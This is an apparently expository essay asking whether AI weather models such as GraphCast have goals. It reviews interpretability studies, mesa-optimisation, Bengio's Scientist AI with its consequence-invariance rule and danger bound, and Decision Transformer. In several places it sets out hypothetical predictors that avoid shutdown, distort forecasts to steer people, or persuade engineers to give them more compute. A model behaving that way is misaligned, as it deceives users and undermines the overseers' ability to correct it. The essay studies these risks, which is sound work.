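In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether GraphCast has one component for cyclones, as the phrase "the cyclone feature" suggests. They used 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, and trained five autoencoders from different random starting points at each of the 16 layers. They measured how well each feature matched a storm's position, its intensity and the shape of its pressure field.

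In their reference autoencoder at layer 8, the best feature for position had a median F1 of 0.51, and the next best had 0.20. To measure how widely each property is spread, they gave every feature a share p of the total match, with the shares adding up to 1, and computed

effective number of features = 1 / Σ p²

The measure equals 4 when four features have equal shares and 1 when one feature has the whole share. It was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity, so information about a cyclone is spread across many features. The information is also not fully separated by property, because position and pressure structure share a handful of features.

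The individual features also depend on the autoencoder. Across the five autoencoders at layer 8, the best F1 for position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and in one of them different features best matched position and pressure. The overall arrangement was similar in all five. Liu and colleagues conclude that a researcher should not identify a cyclone with one feature, since another training run may divide the same information differently.

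They also compared each layer's best position feature with the storm's position at the time of the input and six hours later. Up to layer 7, the feature matched the present position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards it matched the later position better, and from layer 9 the same was true of the pressure structure. The forecast therefore seems to take shape about halfway through the processor, at least for cyclones.

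Liu and colleagues point out that these matches do not show that GraphCast uses the features. Showing that would require interventions like those on Hurricane Ida. They also did not test how much the results depend on the size of the autoencoder or the number of active features.

### How the forecast takes shape layer by layer

Another method turns the internal numbers back into weather maps. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, stopped GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, a model with a coarser grid, after each layer and passed the numbers to the model's own decoder. The decoder expects numbers in the form they take after the last layer, so the researchers first trained a translator for each layer:

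translated numbers = W × numbers + c

The same W and c apply everywhere on Earth. In all three models, the decoded forecast improved with almost every layer. Large-scale patterns appeared before small ones. In GraphCast, the typical wavelength of the changes to the 500-hectopascal surface fell from about 3,000 kilometres at the start to under 600 at the last layer. Wind and pressure were in balance at large scales from the beginning and came into balance gradually at smaller scales.

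Much of the forecast existed before the processor had done anything. For most quantities, GraphCast's error without any message passing was already between 30 and 70% of the error of a forecast of no change. This is possible because each node already has information about the surrounding area at two moments, which shows which way the weather is moving. Some of the reduction in error may also come from the translator, which was trained to predict the final numbers from the early ones and so could be doing a little forecasting itself.

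*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) presents open-source software for exploring these numbers. Even a small version of GraphCast produces 84 million of them per step. The user picks a region on a map, and the tool shows the most active of the 512 numbers and the combinations of them that vary most within the region. In one example, the researchers chose a trough of low pressure over North America. The leading combination had a pair of positive and negative patches at each trough around the northern mid-latitudes, and a day later the pairs had moved with the troughs. In a second example, they chose a region around the southern edge of the Sahara, and the leading combination closely followed humidity throughout the tropics.

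These two cases are qualitative, and Tempest and colleagues present the tool as a way to generate hypotheses. Neuron 360 contributes to both the trough pattern and the humidity pattern, but it is also strongly active over most of Africa for no known reason. The researchers also noticed that the maps after the fourth layer looked almost the same as those after the sixteenth, but they had applied a translator trained to make the two as similar as possible.

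### What a goal would look like

To have a goal, the network would need, besides features for hurricanes and humidity, something that ranks possible outcomes, and that ranking would have to influence the output. The cyclone feature only represents storms. When researchers strengthen it, GraphCast forecasts a stronger storm, much as a person would after coming to believe that the storm was stronger. A preference for weak storms would instead push the forecast away from what the rest of the network indicated and toward whatever led to weaker storms.

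A tendency to return to some state would not be enough to show that a network has a goal. After an unusually warm start, GraphCast predicts land temperatures that are too low, which looks a little like what a thermostat does. But a network that has learned what temperatures usually follow a given weather pattern would make the same error without preferring any temperature over another.

The rollout is the most promising place to look, because multi-step training could have rewarded GraphCast for adding signals to its early forecasts that its later steps could use, like the extra 0.01 in the two-step toy case. A researcher could search the early forecasts for patterns that do not correspond to any weather but that later steps respond to, and then remove them. If the later forecasts got worse, the network would be using its forecasts to pass information to itself, though this would still be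 far from wanting anything to happen in the world.

None of the five studies of weather models described above did this. They looked for cyclones, heatwaves, humidity and the stages of a forecast. Except in the experiments on altered storms, the analyses of GraphCast's internal numbers also used single forecast steps, so they could hardly have revealed a signal from one step to the next.

Even a deliberate search might miss a goal. GraphCast forecasts large-scale pressure patterns well, so it presumably represents blocking in some form, but MacMillan and Ouellette looked for a blocking feature and didn't find a good one. Their autoencoder covered only the numbers at the nodes, while GraphCast also passes information between layers along more than 300,000 edges. A method that can miss a common, clearly defined weather pattern could also miss a goal that nobody knows how to describe.

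These studies should change our minds only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we begin with a 10% probability that GraphCast contains a goal, and that a study of cyclones would have a 2% chance of happening to find it. If the study finds no goal, the probability should fall to 9.8%. If a study designed to find goals, with an 80% chance of success, found none, the probability should fall to about 2%. The main reasons to think GraphCast has no goal are still its data and its training.

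### A learned optimiser without a goal in the world

If researchers found something inside a weather model that searches for the best option by some criterion, it would be a learned optimiser. Whether it also counted as a goal would depend on what the criterion was about, as an example from much simpler networks shows.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. Each sequence came from an artificial system in which a fixed rule, plus some noise, turns each state into the next. In the simplest version, the rule is multiplication by a matrix. The researchers drew a new random matrix for every sequence, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorising one. They had to work out the rule from the part of the sequence they had already received.

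The best approach is to find the rule Φ that best fits the sequence so far, then apply it to the latest state. This means minimising

L(Φ) = Σ ½ (next state − Φ × state)²

where the sum covers all the transitions up to the present. If the states are single numbers and the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2, then L(Φ) = ½(4 − 8Φ)² + ½(2 − 4Φ)². A standard way to minimise this is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves Φ a little in the direction that lowers L. Starting from 0, with a step size of 0.01, it gives:

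| Steps taken | Φ | L(Φ) | Predicted next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.016 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 0.0006 | 0.992 |

The exact answer is Φ = 0.5, which predicts 1. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out one such step. They then trained a one-layer network on ordinary next-step prediction, and it learned to do almost exactly this because doing so lowers the training loss.

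Deeper networks also transformed the data so that this fit converged faster. The evidence for full-size transformers is less direct, but several results support the same conclusion. The correct next element became easier to read from the networks' internal numbers with each layer and each additional element of the sequence. The networks' errors also fell with sequence length almost exactly as the fitting procedure's did, although the researchers had tuned that procedure for accuracy, not to imitate the networks.

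In systems with many dimensions, fitting a rule works much better than looking up the most similar earlier state and copying what came after it, which is a rival explanation of what the networks do. The trained networks could also fit simple input–output relationships that were not part of their training, though not optimally. Von Oswald and colleagues call the rule-fitting procedure a mesa-optimiser, a term from theoretical work by Hubinger and others, and say that researchers still need to study how it works outside such controlled settings.

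This optimiser's criterion measures only how well a rule fits numbers the network has already received. Suppose someone used the predictions to trade shares, and the trades changed later prices. The network would compute the same Φ from the same sequence, and so make the same prediction, whatever the trades did. If the new prices became part of its input, it would fit a rule to those as well, but it would still not select a prediction for its effect on them. A predictor can therefore contain an optimiser without having a goal for the world. The example does not show that every learned optimiser has such a harmless criterion.

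None of the studies of weather models above tested for a learned optimiser. The closest finding comes from Beylich and colleagues, who saw a layer-by-layer improvement that resembles the steps in the table. But they did not identify a quantity that the layers minimise, or claim that one exists. Forecast error can't be that quantity, because computing it requires the future weather, which the network doesn't have. The imbalance between wind and pressure at small scales might be a candidate, since the network could compute it and it falls from layer to layer, but it would also fall if each layer simply added more realistic detail.

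GraphCast has less need for such a procedure than von Oswald's networks. The rule those networks had to fit changed with every sequence, while the laws of the atmosphere are the same in every forecast, so training can store them permanently in the network. GraphCast also receives only two weather states, and so has only one transition to fit. AI-DOP, ECMWF's prototype, would be a better place to look, because it has to work out the state of the atmosphere from 30 hours of scattered measurements. A network might well learn to do this by searching for the state that best agrees with the measurements. Those measurements are already complete when the forecast begins, so no forecast could improve the fit by changing the weather.

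## Why might training on prediction keep a model free of goals?

A model trained only to predict might stay free of goals because a goal would make its predictions worse. Suppose the most accurate wind forecast for a port is 30 metres per second, but a network that has the goal of emptying the harbour forecasts 33 so that ships will leave. Under squared error, the extra 3 raises the expected loss by 3² = 9. An accidental error of the same size would raise it just as much, and training would correct either one by lowering the forecast to 30. If the loss is as low as it can go, the data determine the forecast and a goal can't change it.

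*Using predictors in corrigible systems* makes this argument about an ideal predictor, whose probabilities match the evidence exactly. If it distorted a forecast to achieve something later, the distortion would be an error in that forecast, and an ideal predictor makes no errors. The post excludes forecasts that can make themselves come true, because several different forecasts may then be equally accurate. The post is about corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown. A system with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. An ideal predictor has no such reason, and it would have to distort a forecast to interfere with the off switch.

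Some writers on AI safety call this property goal agnosticism. An online *FAQ* on the subject requires that nobody could describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. GraphCast's forecasts depend on the starting state, so it forecasts a hurricane over Florida from one state and clear skies there from another. A network with an unconditional preference for rain would lean towards rain in both cases, which would raise its loss on the many dry periods in nearly forty years of ERA5 data.

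GraphCast's loss is also unusually detailed. Each one-step training update compares about 7.5 billion forecast values with the record (227 quantities at 1,038,240 points for 32 dates). Neighbouring values are closely related, so this amounts to far fewer than 7.5 billion independent checks, but it still shows where each forecast was wrong and in which direction. By contrast, a system that learns a game by reinforcement learning may receive a single number after a hundred moves, and many different strategies could have earned it. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* lists the absence of such delayed, infrequent rewards among the main reasons to expect that a predictor won't scheme over the long term.

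### A preference for accuracy itself

The argument so far rules out only preferences that make forecasts less accurate during training, and a preference for accuracy does not. A network that tries to keep its errors small and a network that merely computes a forecast could give the same output on every training date. They would differ only if the first had a chance to make the world easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues mention an extreme case, a system that converts the whole world into computing hardware to predict better. They exclude it by assuming that the predictor is myopic.

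They are fairly hopeful that training can produce such a predictor, because prediction is a simple objective for a network to learn. But keeping errors small is also a simple objective, and a network could pursue it by trying to make the weather more predictable. GraphCast could hardly behave differently under the two objectives, because to try this it would need to represent some link from its forecasts to the weather, and its training data contain no evidence of one.

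Training pushes a model to match the weather record, even where the record is wrong about the atmosphere. Hubinger and colleagues compare training data to the view from a camera, because a predictor learns what the camera will show, including any faults in the picture. ERA5 makes cyclone winds too weak, and a model that learned this error perfectly would have a lower loss than one that forecast the true winds. So when the data determine a model's output, that output includes the data's errors.

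### The laws of physics as a model predictor

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that the laws of physics determine what will happen but have no preference about it, and that a good simulator of those laws would be trustworthy for the same reason. He treats agency as a matter of degree and puts the laws of physics at zero. The talk covers the research behind his nonprofit, LawZero, which hopes to train AI systems that understand the world without having preferences about it.

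The comparison with physical equations suits weather models better than most AI, since many are trained on ERA5, which comes partly from a physics-based model. It shows that accurate prediction doesn't require preferences, at least when people write the equations, but training searches through a huge number of possible networks and may not find one that also lacks preferences. A simulation detailed enough to include people would also contain their goals, even though the physical laws it followed had none.

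In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a design called Scientist AI and give a partial proof that it would be safe. The design's central component, the predictor Q, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability that the statement is true. That probability is meant to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a perfect reasoner would assign after starting from given initial beliefs (the prior) and accounting for all the data.

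For example, suppose two theories of the weather seem equally likely at first, but the recorded data are twice as probable under the first as under the second. Their posterior probabilities are then ⅔ and ⅓. If the first theory puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 90% and the second at 30%, the posterior chance is ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 30% = 70%. This calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone wants rain, so the answer can't be strategic, though it may still be wrong if the data are poor or both theories are false. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest, and they require a training loss that reaches zero only when Q matches the posterior on every question.

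### Training that ignores consequences

A disinterested target isn't enough if the training process rewards something else. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers would bring about once people used them. This covers the loss, the rule for adjusting the network, and the choice between saved versions. It applies to both real consequences and those the system only anticipates. Bengio explains in his talk that a system that modelled the effects of its own forecasts could otherwise learn to bias them in ways that reduced its future errors, for instance by persuading engineers to give it more computing power.

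The rule still allows the predictor to answer questions about consequences. It may learn to forecast how people will react to its forecasts, as long as training never favours one reaction over another.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically:

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

Here ν is the probability that one training update turns the predictor Q_{t−1} into Q_t, and σ is any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in tomorrow's toss of a fair coin. If training would go differently after the swap, something in it favours heads or tails.

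Their worked example is a number z that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of an upward move equals whatever chance the predictor announces, within limits of ¼ and ¾, so every announcement in that range is accurate. A predictor with the goal of bringing z to 5 could announce ¾ whenever z was below 5 and ¼ whenever it was above. But the situation is symmetrical about zero, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces ¾ at z = 3 must announce ¼ at z = −3, which makes z more likely to move away from 5. It therefore can't steer towards 5 from both 3 and −3. It could still steer towards 0, because reflection about zero leaves that target unchanged. Consequence invariance thus rules out many preferences, but not those that share the symmetry of the situation.

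Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself has this symmetry. They have not worked out exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the plain rule, and they say it would be hard to test a trained system for the condition from the outside.

### Does GraphCast follow the rule?

Bengio and colleagues do not discuss weather models, but GraphCast's training is easy to compare with the plain rule. The training data were complete before GraphCast made any forecasts, and even multi-step training uses no feedback from deployment.

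The choice between versions also passes this test. Lam and colleagues chose details such as the number of input states and the weights on surface quantities during development, when they could compare forecasts only with past weather.

Newer models learn from more recent data, which may contain people's reactions to earlier forecasts. Bengio and colleagues' rule allows this, since it lets observed consequences enter the data for a later training run as ordinary records. A model that learned from them would get better at predicting how people react, but its loss would not favour any particular reaction. By contrast, the content recommender that Kenton and colleagues examined is scored on the number of predicted clicks, so training favours reactions that raise that number.

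A weather agency could innocently break the letter of the rule by running four new models side by side for a year and keeping the one with the best live scores. Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid selecting a model by errors measured after deployment. The harm would be tiny, because if one in a million such models had some dangerous property, picking the best of four could raise the chance of getting one to four in a million at most. Selection becomes powerful over many rounds, when each new model descends from the last winner, and then only if the models differ in how much they influence what they are scored on. Forecasts barely affect the weather, so live scores favour accuracy much as scores on old records do.

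GraphCast also differs from the Scientist AI proposal because its squared-error loss favours a single average forecast rather than the posterior, which is a set of probabilities. GenCast and WeatherNext 2 are closer to the proposal in this respect. None of the three answers questions about the effects of its own forecasts, which Scientist AI would have to do.

### How rare would a dangerous predictor be?

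Bengio and colleagues argue that training which never rewards harmful behaviour is very unlikely to produce a seriously harmful predictor by accident, because serious harm requires many well-chosen errors. Bengio uses the board game Go as an example. If only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn and a game lasts a hundred turns, a player who moves at random has a 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, chance of playing a winning game. He proposes the logarithm of such a number as a measure of agency. In this example, a winning strategy takes about 664 bits to specify.

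In the 2026 paper, the predictor also works behind a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimate of that increase, so a bad predictor could wrongly let its own answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its released answers would still raise those odds by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers at all. This definition measures the increase by the posterior, not by the predictor's own estimate or the actual outcome. Their main theorem is:

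probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two terms, they sort all possible predictors into bands with about the same loss. R_shell describes predictors before training, when their internal numbers are still random. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. The comparison is between networks of equal loss because training is supposed to lower the loss, and the theorem needs to separate this from any drift towards danger. With invented numbers:

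| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training | Factor | Share of trained predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 per million | 6 per million | 3 | 10% |
| Low | 1 per million | 10 per million | 10 | 90% |

Here R_shell is 2 per million and C_bad is 10, so the bound is 20 per million. The true figure is 10% of 6 plus 90% of 10, or 9.6 per million. The bound is higher because it combines the worst share from one band with the worst factor from the other. Proving the bound is easy, because no band can exceed the product, so an average over the bands can't either. It is harder to determine whether the two terms are small.

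For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues offer a geometric argument. Picture a predictor's errors as an arrow with one coordinate for each question it might receive. Predictors in the same band have arrows of about the same length that point in different directions. Suppose there are d questions and the harm depends on m of them. If every direction is equally likely, those m questions account for a share b = m/d of the squared length on average, and the chance that they account for a larger share v is at most

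exp[ −(d/2) × ( v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)) ) ]

If 100 of a million questions matter, they account for 0.01% of the squared error on average. If a predictor needed at least 1% of its squared error on those questions to be dangerous, the formula would put the chance of a dangerous predictor below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰.

Numbers this small depend on the assumption that every direction is equally likely, which isn't true of trained networks. When MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened one feature inside GraphCast, the cyclones it forecast became stronger. A single internal change could therefore exaggerate a hundred storms, without a hundred separate coincidences. Real forecasts also contain coordinated errors that nobody attributes to a shared plan, such as the low land temperatures that three models predicted from warm starting conditions. Bengio and colleagues don't assume that errors are independent,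 and they note in general terms that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie along directions that many networks share. This leaves the narrower claim that few coordinated errors amount to a plan for harm. That claim is plausible, but multiplying small probabilities doesn't establish it.

R_shell is also hard to interpret at low loss. It depends partly on how many of the random networks that predict well by luck would be dangerous, but nobody could draw enough versions of GraphCast with random internal numbers to find one that forecasts the weather. Bengio and colleagues say that neither term can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that R_shell isn't small by finding many dangerous predictors at the same level of loss, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small.

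The argument that C_bad is small depends on training being consequence-invariant. If no training signal favours dangerous predictors, training can increase their share only if danger happens to correlate with something training does respond to, such as accuracy. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking for such correlations by testing whether the quantities that guide training also predict which networks, at equal loss, are dangerous in some simplified sense. This work could start with small weather models, which take little compute to train. A researcher could train several hundred, measure what share consistently overstate storms near one chosen city, and see whether that share grows during training among models with equal loss.

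Three further premises lie outside the theorem. The first is that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail, although the acceptable risks from many individual answers could add up to too much. The second is that the prior and the data were not chosen to produce a harmful posterior. The third is that someone has specified the right harm, which Bengio and colleagues describe as very difficult. A reader who doubts that C_bad is small can use a simpler result: if training eventually brings the predictor to a safe posterior, the finished predictor is also safe. But this result applies only to the end point, which real training stops short of.

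### Inputs unlike the training data

If a network has low loss, we know what it does only on inputs similar to its training data. Two networks could make the same forecasts for every day from 1979 to 2017 but different ones for a hotter world. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues think there is no safe way to use a model if all we know is that it was trained to predict.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a good predictor should be uncertain where the data leave a question open, and that users can then treat its answers with caution. They worry about unjustified confidence, such as a probability above 95% where the posterior gives less than 90%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, though they accept that isolated cases could remain after any finite amount of training. But the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions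 people will actually ask, which is the point in dispute.

Weather models fail on unfamiliar inputs. A FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them, and forecasts from warm starting conditions drifted back towards the climate of the training data. In both cases the error pulls the forecast towards familiar weather, as we would expect from a network that lacks relevant training examples. A goal would produce errors that favoured a particular result, whether or not it was familiar. This is modest evidence that the models have no goals, since the researchers chose their tests to study meteorology, not goals.

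WeatherNext 2 has a rough version of the caution that Bengio and colleagues want. It combines four separately trained networks, and the spread of the ensemble grows where their forecasts differ. GraphCast gives a single forecast with no such warning. Still, even a very strange input to GraphCast describes a state of the atmosphere, and so does the output. The narrow range of these inputs and outputs, rather than the proof, makes the reply more convincing for GraphCast than for predictors in general.

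### A learned optimiser with its own aim

Training might also produce a learned optimiser whose criterion differs from the loss, an objection Bengio and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. Training won't correct the difference as long as both favour the same outputs. Suppose a weather network refined its forecasts by searching for the state in which wind and pressure were best balanced. On most days this would improve the forecast, but when the real wind was out of balance, the network would still choose a balanced state and get the forecast wrong. Such an optimiser would have its own aim, though that aim would concern the numbers in the forecast, not the world.

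Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors makes no difference to the bound. To cause serious harm, an optimiser would have to produce a long, coordinated series of wrong answers about safety, and such a predictor counts as dangerous under the theorem whatever goes on inside it. They also argue that Scientist AI can support an answer with a chain of plain-language statements, each with a probability. A hidden aim would then either appear in the statements or make the probabilities inconsistent, which would raise the loss. They admit that a network might hold information that it can't put into words, so they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a network to report what it represents internally.

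The first reply is correct as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on C_bad. A learned optimiser could coordinate many outputs, and training can favour optimisers because they predict well, as it did in the networks of von Oswald and colleagues. By making optimisers more common, training could therefore make dangerous predictors more common too, even without any signal about consequences.

The argument still has some support, because training for accuracy doesn't favour an optimiser with a criterion about the outside world. The optimiser that von Oswald and colleagues found looked for a rule that fitted numbers the network had already received. A preference about the world would use some of the network's limited capacity without lowering the loss. A harmful optimiser therefore seems unlikely, particularly in a weather model, but nobody has estimated how unlikely.

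### Facts and claims

Scientist AI would learn mostly from text, and a lot of text is mistaken or written to persuade. A network that learns to continue such text may learn to imitate its writers, including their aims. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* holds that a predictor can write out the plans of a goal-seeking character without sharing the character's goals. Bengio and colleagues prefer not to train on raw text, so their system would first rewrite every source to give facts and claims different forms. A proven theorem or a direct measurement would appear as a plain statement, while the assertion that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards would appear as something the Flat Earth Society wrote in 2025.

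The predictor would then have to explain why someone made each claim, always considering that the claim might be true. Once the predictor had enough training, users could ask it whether something is true and get an answer to that question rather than a prediction of what a person would probably say. So far, Bengio and colleagues have given only a set of requirements, without an algorithm for rewriting the text. In the talk, Bengio says he can't completely rule out that the predictor's statements would drift away from their ordinary meaning.

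Weather models reach high accuracy on fixed data with no signal from deployment, so they illustrate the part of the argument about training. They have little bearing on the part about text. The closest parallel is how ECMWF makes reanalyses such as ERA5. It treats a thermometer reading of 31 °C as evidence of the air temperature, not proof, and weighs it against other observations and a physical model, much as Scientist AI would weigh a claim. But a thermometer's errors don't come from motives, as people's false claims can. The success of models trained on ERA5 is therefore no evidence that a network could learn from text people wrote without also learning to pursue their goals.

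## Would a model trained on broader data stay free of goals?

Nobody knows yet whether a model trained on broader data would stay free of goals. Weather models provide little evidence, because their data contain almost nothing from which a network could learn a goal. Networks trained on records of people and their actions use much the same kind of loss, and they can write as if they wanted something or steer towards a result that a user requests. It is less clear whether such a network has a goal of its own.

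### The narrow-data explanation

On this view, GraphCast has no goals because it could not have acquired one from its training data. Knowing where a woman is going helps predict where she will be in ten minutes, because she will take another street if the first is closed. Nothing in the atmosphere changes course to reach a destination. The next state of the air follows from its present state, so a network that forecasts weather gains no accuracy by representing destinations or working out how to reach them. A network that predicts people does gain accuracy this way, and once it can work out how people can reach their goals, it already has much of what it would need to pursue a goal of its own.

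To pursue a goal through its forecasts, a model would also need to know how those forecasts affect what people do. Even if GraphCast somehow acquired a preference for empty harbours, it could not learn from ERA5 that people read its forecasts or that captains leave when warned of high winds. The preference would therefore not affect the forecasts, and training could neither strengthen nor remove it.

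If this explanation is right, GraphCast lacks goals because of what ERA5 contains, which is very little evidence about prediction in general. A network trained with the same loss on broader data might then acquire goals. The rival explanation is that learning to predict doesn't create goals, whatever the data contain.

### Language models learn what writers want

A base language model has had only one kind of training, which is to predict the next token of existing text. People wrote most of that text for a purpose. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that such a model learns to infer what a writer believes and wants, because this helps it to predict what the writer will say next. In his account, a text comes about in stages:

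beliefs and desires → intention → text

The model sees only the last stage, but it predicts better if it can work back to the earlier ones.

Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed only the statements in set A, a third only those in set B, and a third both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network to predict the articles without telling it who wrote which. A simple linear function could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time.

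That is about as good as possible if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything will draw five statements in a row from the same set one time in 16, and is then indistinguishable from one who believes only that set. Authors who believe everything write a third of the articles, so even a perfect reader would be wrong about 2% of the time. Andreas could also control the author. When he started the network from its average internal state for set-A articles, 89% of the articles it wrote were consistent with set A.

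Larger models show similar behaviour. Andreas describes a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its internal numbers predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer had given a high or low rating, although the network had never seen the ratings. When the researchers held that number at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews. MacMillan and Ouellette did something very similar with the cyclone feature in GraphCast, but the feature here represents a writer's attitude.

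Another of his examples concerns questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A language model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained any information about the questions, so how truthfully the same network answered depended on the sort of writer it had to predict.

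The paper dates from 2022, and not all its evidence concerns base models. Its sample texts about people with different beliefs come from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The encyclopedia and the review network are better evidence about base models, since both learned by prediction alone, but they are much simpler. Andreas says the experiments show representations of narrow aspects of belief and desire that are useful for particular tasks, not general representations of either.

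More recent studies, such as those of GPT-2 and Gemma 2, have mostly tested whether language models prepare for later tokens. Their results are about planning within a text. A model could plan a whole paragraph without having any goal for what people do after reading it.

### Predicting an agent and being one

Andreas doesn't conclude that a language model is an agent. His encyclopedia network could imitate any of the writers it learned from. It wrote one article as a believer in A and the next as a believer in B, so it held no consistent view of its artificial world. He argues that if a model learns from people who disagree, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything about the points in dispute.

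Likewise, the goals in a base model's text belong to the characters. If a landlord wants a tenant to leave and the tenant wants to stay, a good base model can continue a letter from either of them, and each letter will be as persuasive as its supposed writer would have made it. If the model itself wanted the tenant to stay and weakened the landlord's letters, its training loss would rise, just as a weather model's would if it distorted wind forecasts to empty a harbour.

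This seems right about an accurate predictor, but it is less reassuring than the same claim about GraphCast. GraphCast's forecast of a hurricane does not produce one, but a threat written by a language model is a real threat to whoever receives it, and if someone connects the model to a computer, commands it writes while imitating a hacker will run. The network may have no goal even though the system made up of the network, its prompt and its connection to the world behaves as an agent. This system could pass the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. If the tenant ignores the landlord's first letter, the model will write a different second letter, because that is what a determined landlord would do.

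The imitated landlord also needs a model of how tenants respond and a way to choose arguments that will persuade them. A network that accurately predicts what landlords write must contain both in some form. Further training could then make the network use both for the same purpose in every text it writes. GraphCast has no comparable ability that anyone could redirect, because predicting the weather doesn't require modeling how someone chooses arguments.

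### How a record of actions becomes a policy

Even data in which nobody pursues anything can produce purposeful behaviour. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer to predict actions in recorded games. They wrote each step of a game as three items:

(reward still to come, situation, action)

The first item is the total reward the player went on to receive in that game, which is known once the game is over. The network learned to predict the recorded action from this total, the situation and the preceding steps. Its loss measured only the error of that prediction.

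To make the network play, a user enters the total reward they want and the opening situation. The network predicts the action of a player who went on to get that total, and the system carries it out. The system then lowers the target by any reward received, and the network predicts the next action.

This works because the actions of successful players differ from those of players in general, even if every player moves at random. Bayes' rule gives the difference:

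P(action | success) = P(action) × P(success | action) / P(success)

Suppose random players reach a fork and go left or right equally often. Of those who go left, 6% eventually succeed, compared with 2% of those who go right, so the overall success rate is 4%. Among the successful players, the share who went left is ½ × 6% / 4% = 75%. A network that predicts successful players' moves will therefore go left three times out of four, and with a similar advantage at each later fork, it will succeed far more often than a random player.

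Chen and colleagues tested this in a game with three rooms. The player must pick up a key in the first room, pass through an empty second room and reach a door in the third. The reward comes only at the end, and only if the player took the key. The training data were 10,000 games in which the player moved at random.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.1% |
| Imitating all the recorded games | 1.6% |
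| Conservative Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 13.3% |
| Decision Transformer, with success as the target | 94.6% |
| Imitating only the successful games | 95.1% |

In the last row, plain imitation worked as well as Decision Transformer once someone had removed the failures from the records. The purpose came from sorting the records by result, and it made little difference whether a person sorted them beforehand or the network did so using a label.

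These results weaken one form of the argument that training a model to predict keeps it free of goals. Chen and colleagues trained the network on finished records, so its training was consequence-invariant in the plain sense. Yet the trained system picks up a key because a door comes later. If the designers had put the key elsewhere and recorded new games, the same training would have produced a network that went there. In this respect the system resembles the content recommender that Kenton and colleagues examined. GraphCast, by contrast, was trained on records that contain no actions.

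However, the network doesn't seem to want the reward. When Chen and colleagues varied the target, its score followed the target closely in several games, including Pong. It plays badly when given a low target. A system that wanted to win would ignore that target, so the preference is in the target the user enters.

A choice between a safe option and a gamble shows the same thing. Suppose the safe option always gives a reward of 5, while the gamble gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recorded player who got 10 had gambled, so a network given a target of 10 also gambles, and receives 1 on average. A system trying to maximise its reward would take the safe option. Chen and colleagues recognise that games involving chance need different treatment, and suggest giving the network a target distribution of rewards instead of a single number.

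The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names a different problem, trajectory stitching, as the method's central limitation. Stitching means combining the good opening of one recorded game with the good ending of another to play better than in either. The book describes later variants designed to do this. These variants make the method more useful but also move it away from purely predicting what recorded players did.

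Decision Transformer gives some support to both explanations. Unlike ERA5, its data made purposeful behaviour possible, which fits the narrow-data explanation. But the goal still came from outside the network, as we would expect if prediction alone doesn't create goals.

### Traffic and smoke in Aurora's data

Aurora, one of the five weather models, already predicts something that depends partly on human activity. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) adapted it to forecast air pollution, much of which comes from cars, power stations and factories. They used records from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), which combines observations with a physics-based model of weather and air chemistry. Aurora matched or beat CAMS's own forecasts on 74% of targets.

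CAMS receives estimates of emissions as they change over time. Aurora receives only fixed maps of average human emissions in 2019, so it has to learn the changes from their effects on the air. Bodnar and colleagues added the time of day, the day of the week and the day of the year to Aurora's inputs to help it with what they call "human behaviour". They also mention the pandemic as a difficulty in the training data, because emissions changed in complicated ways during it.

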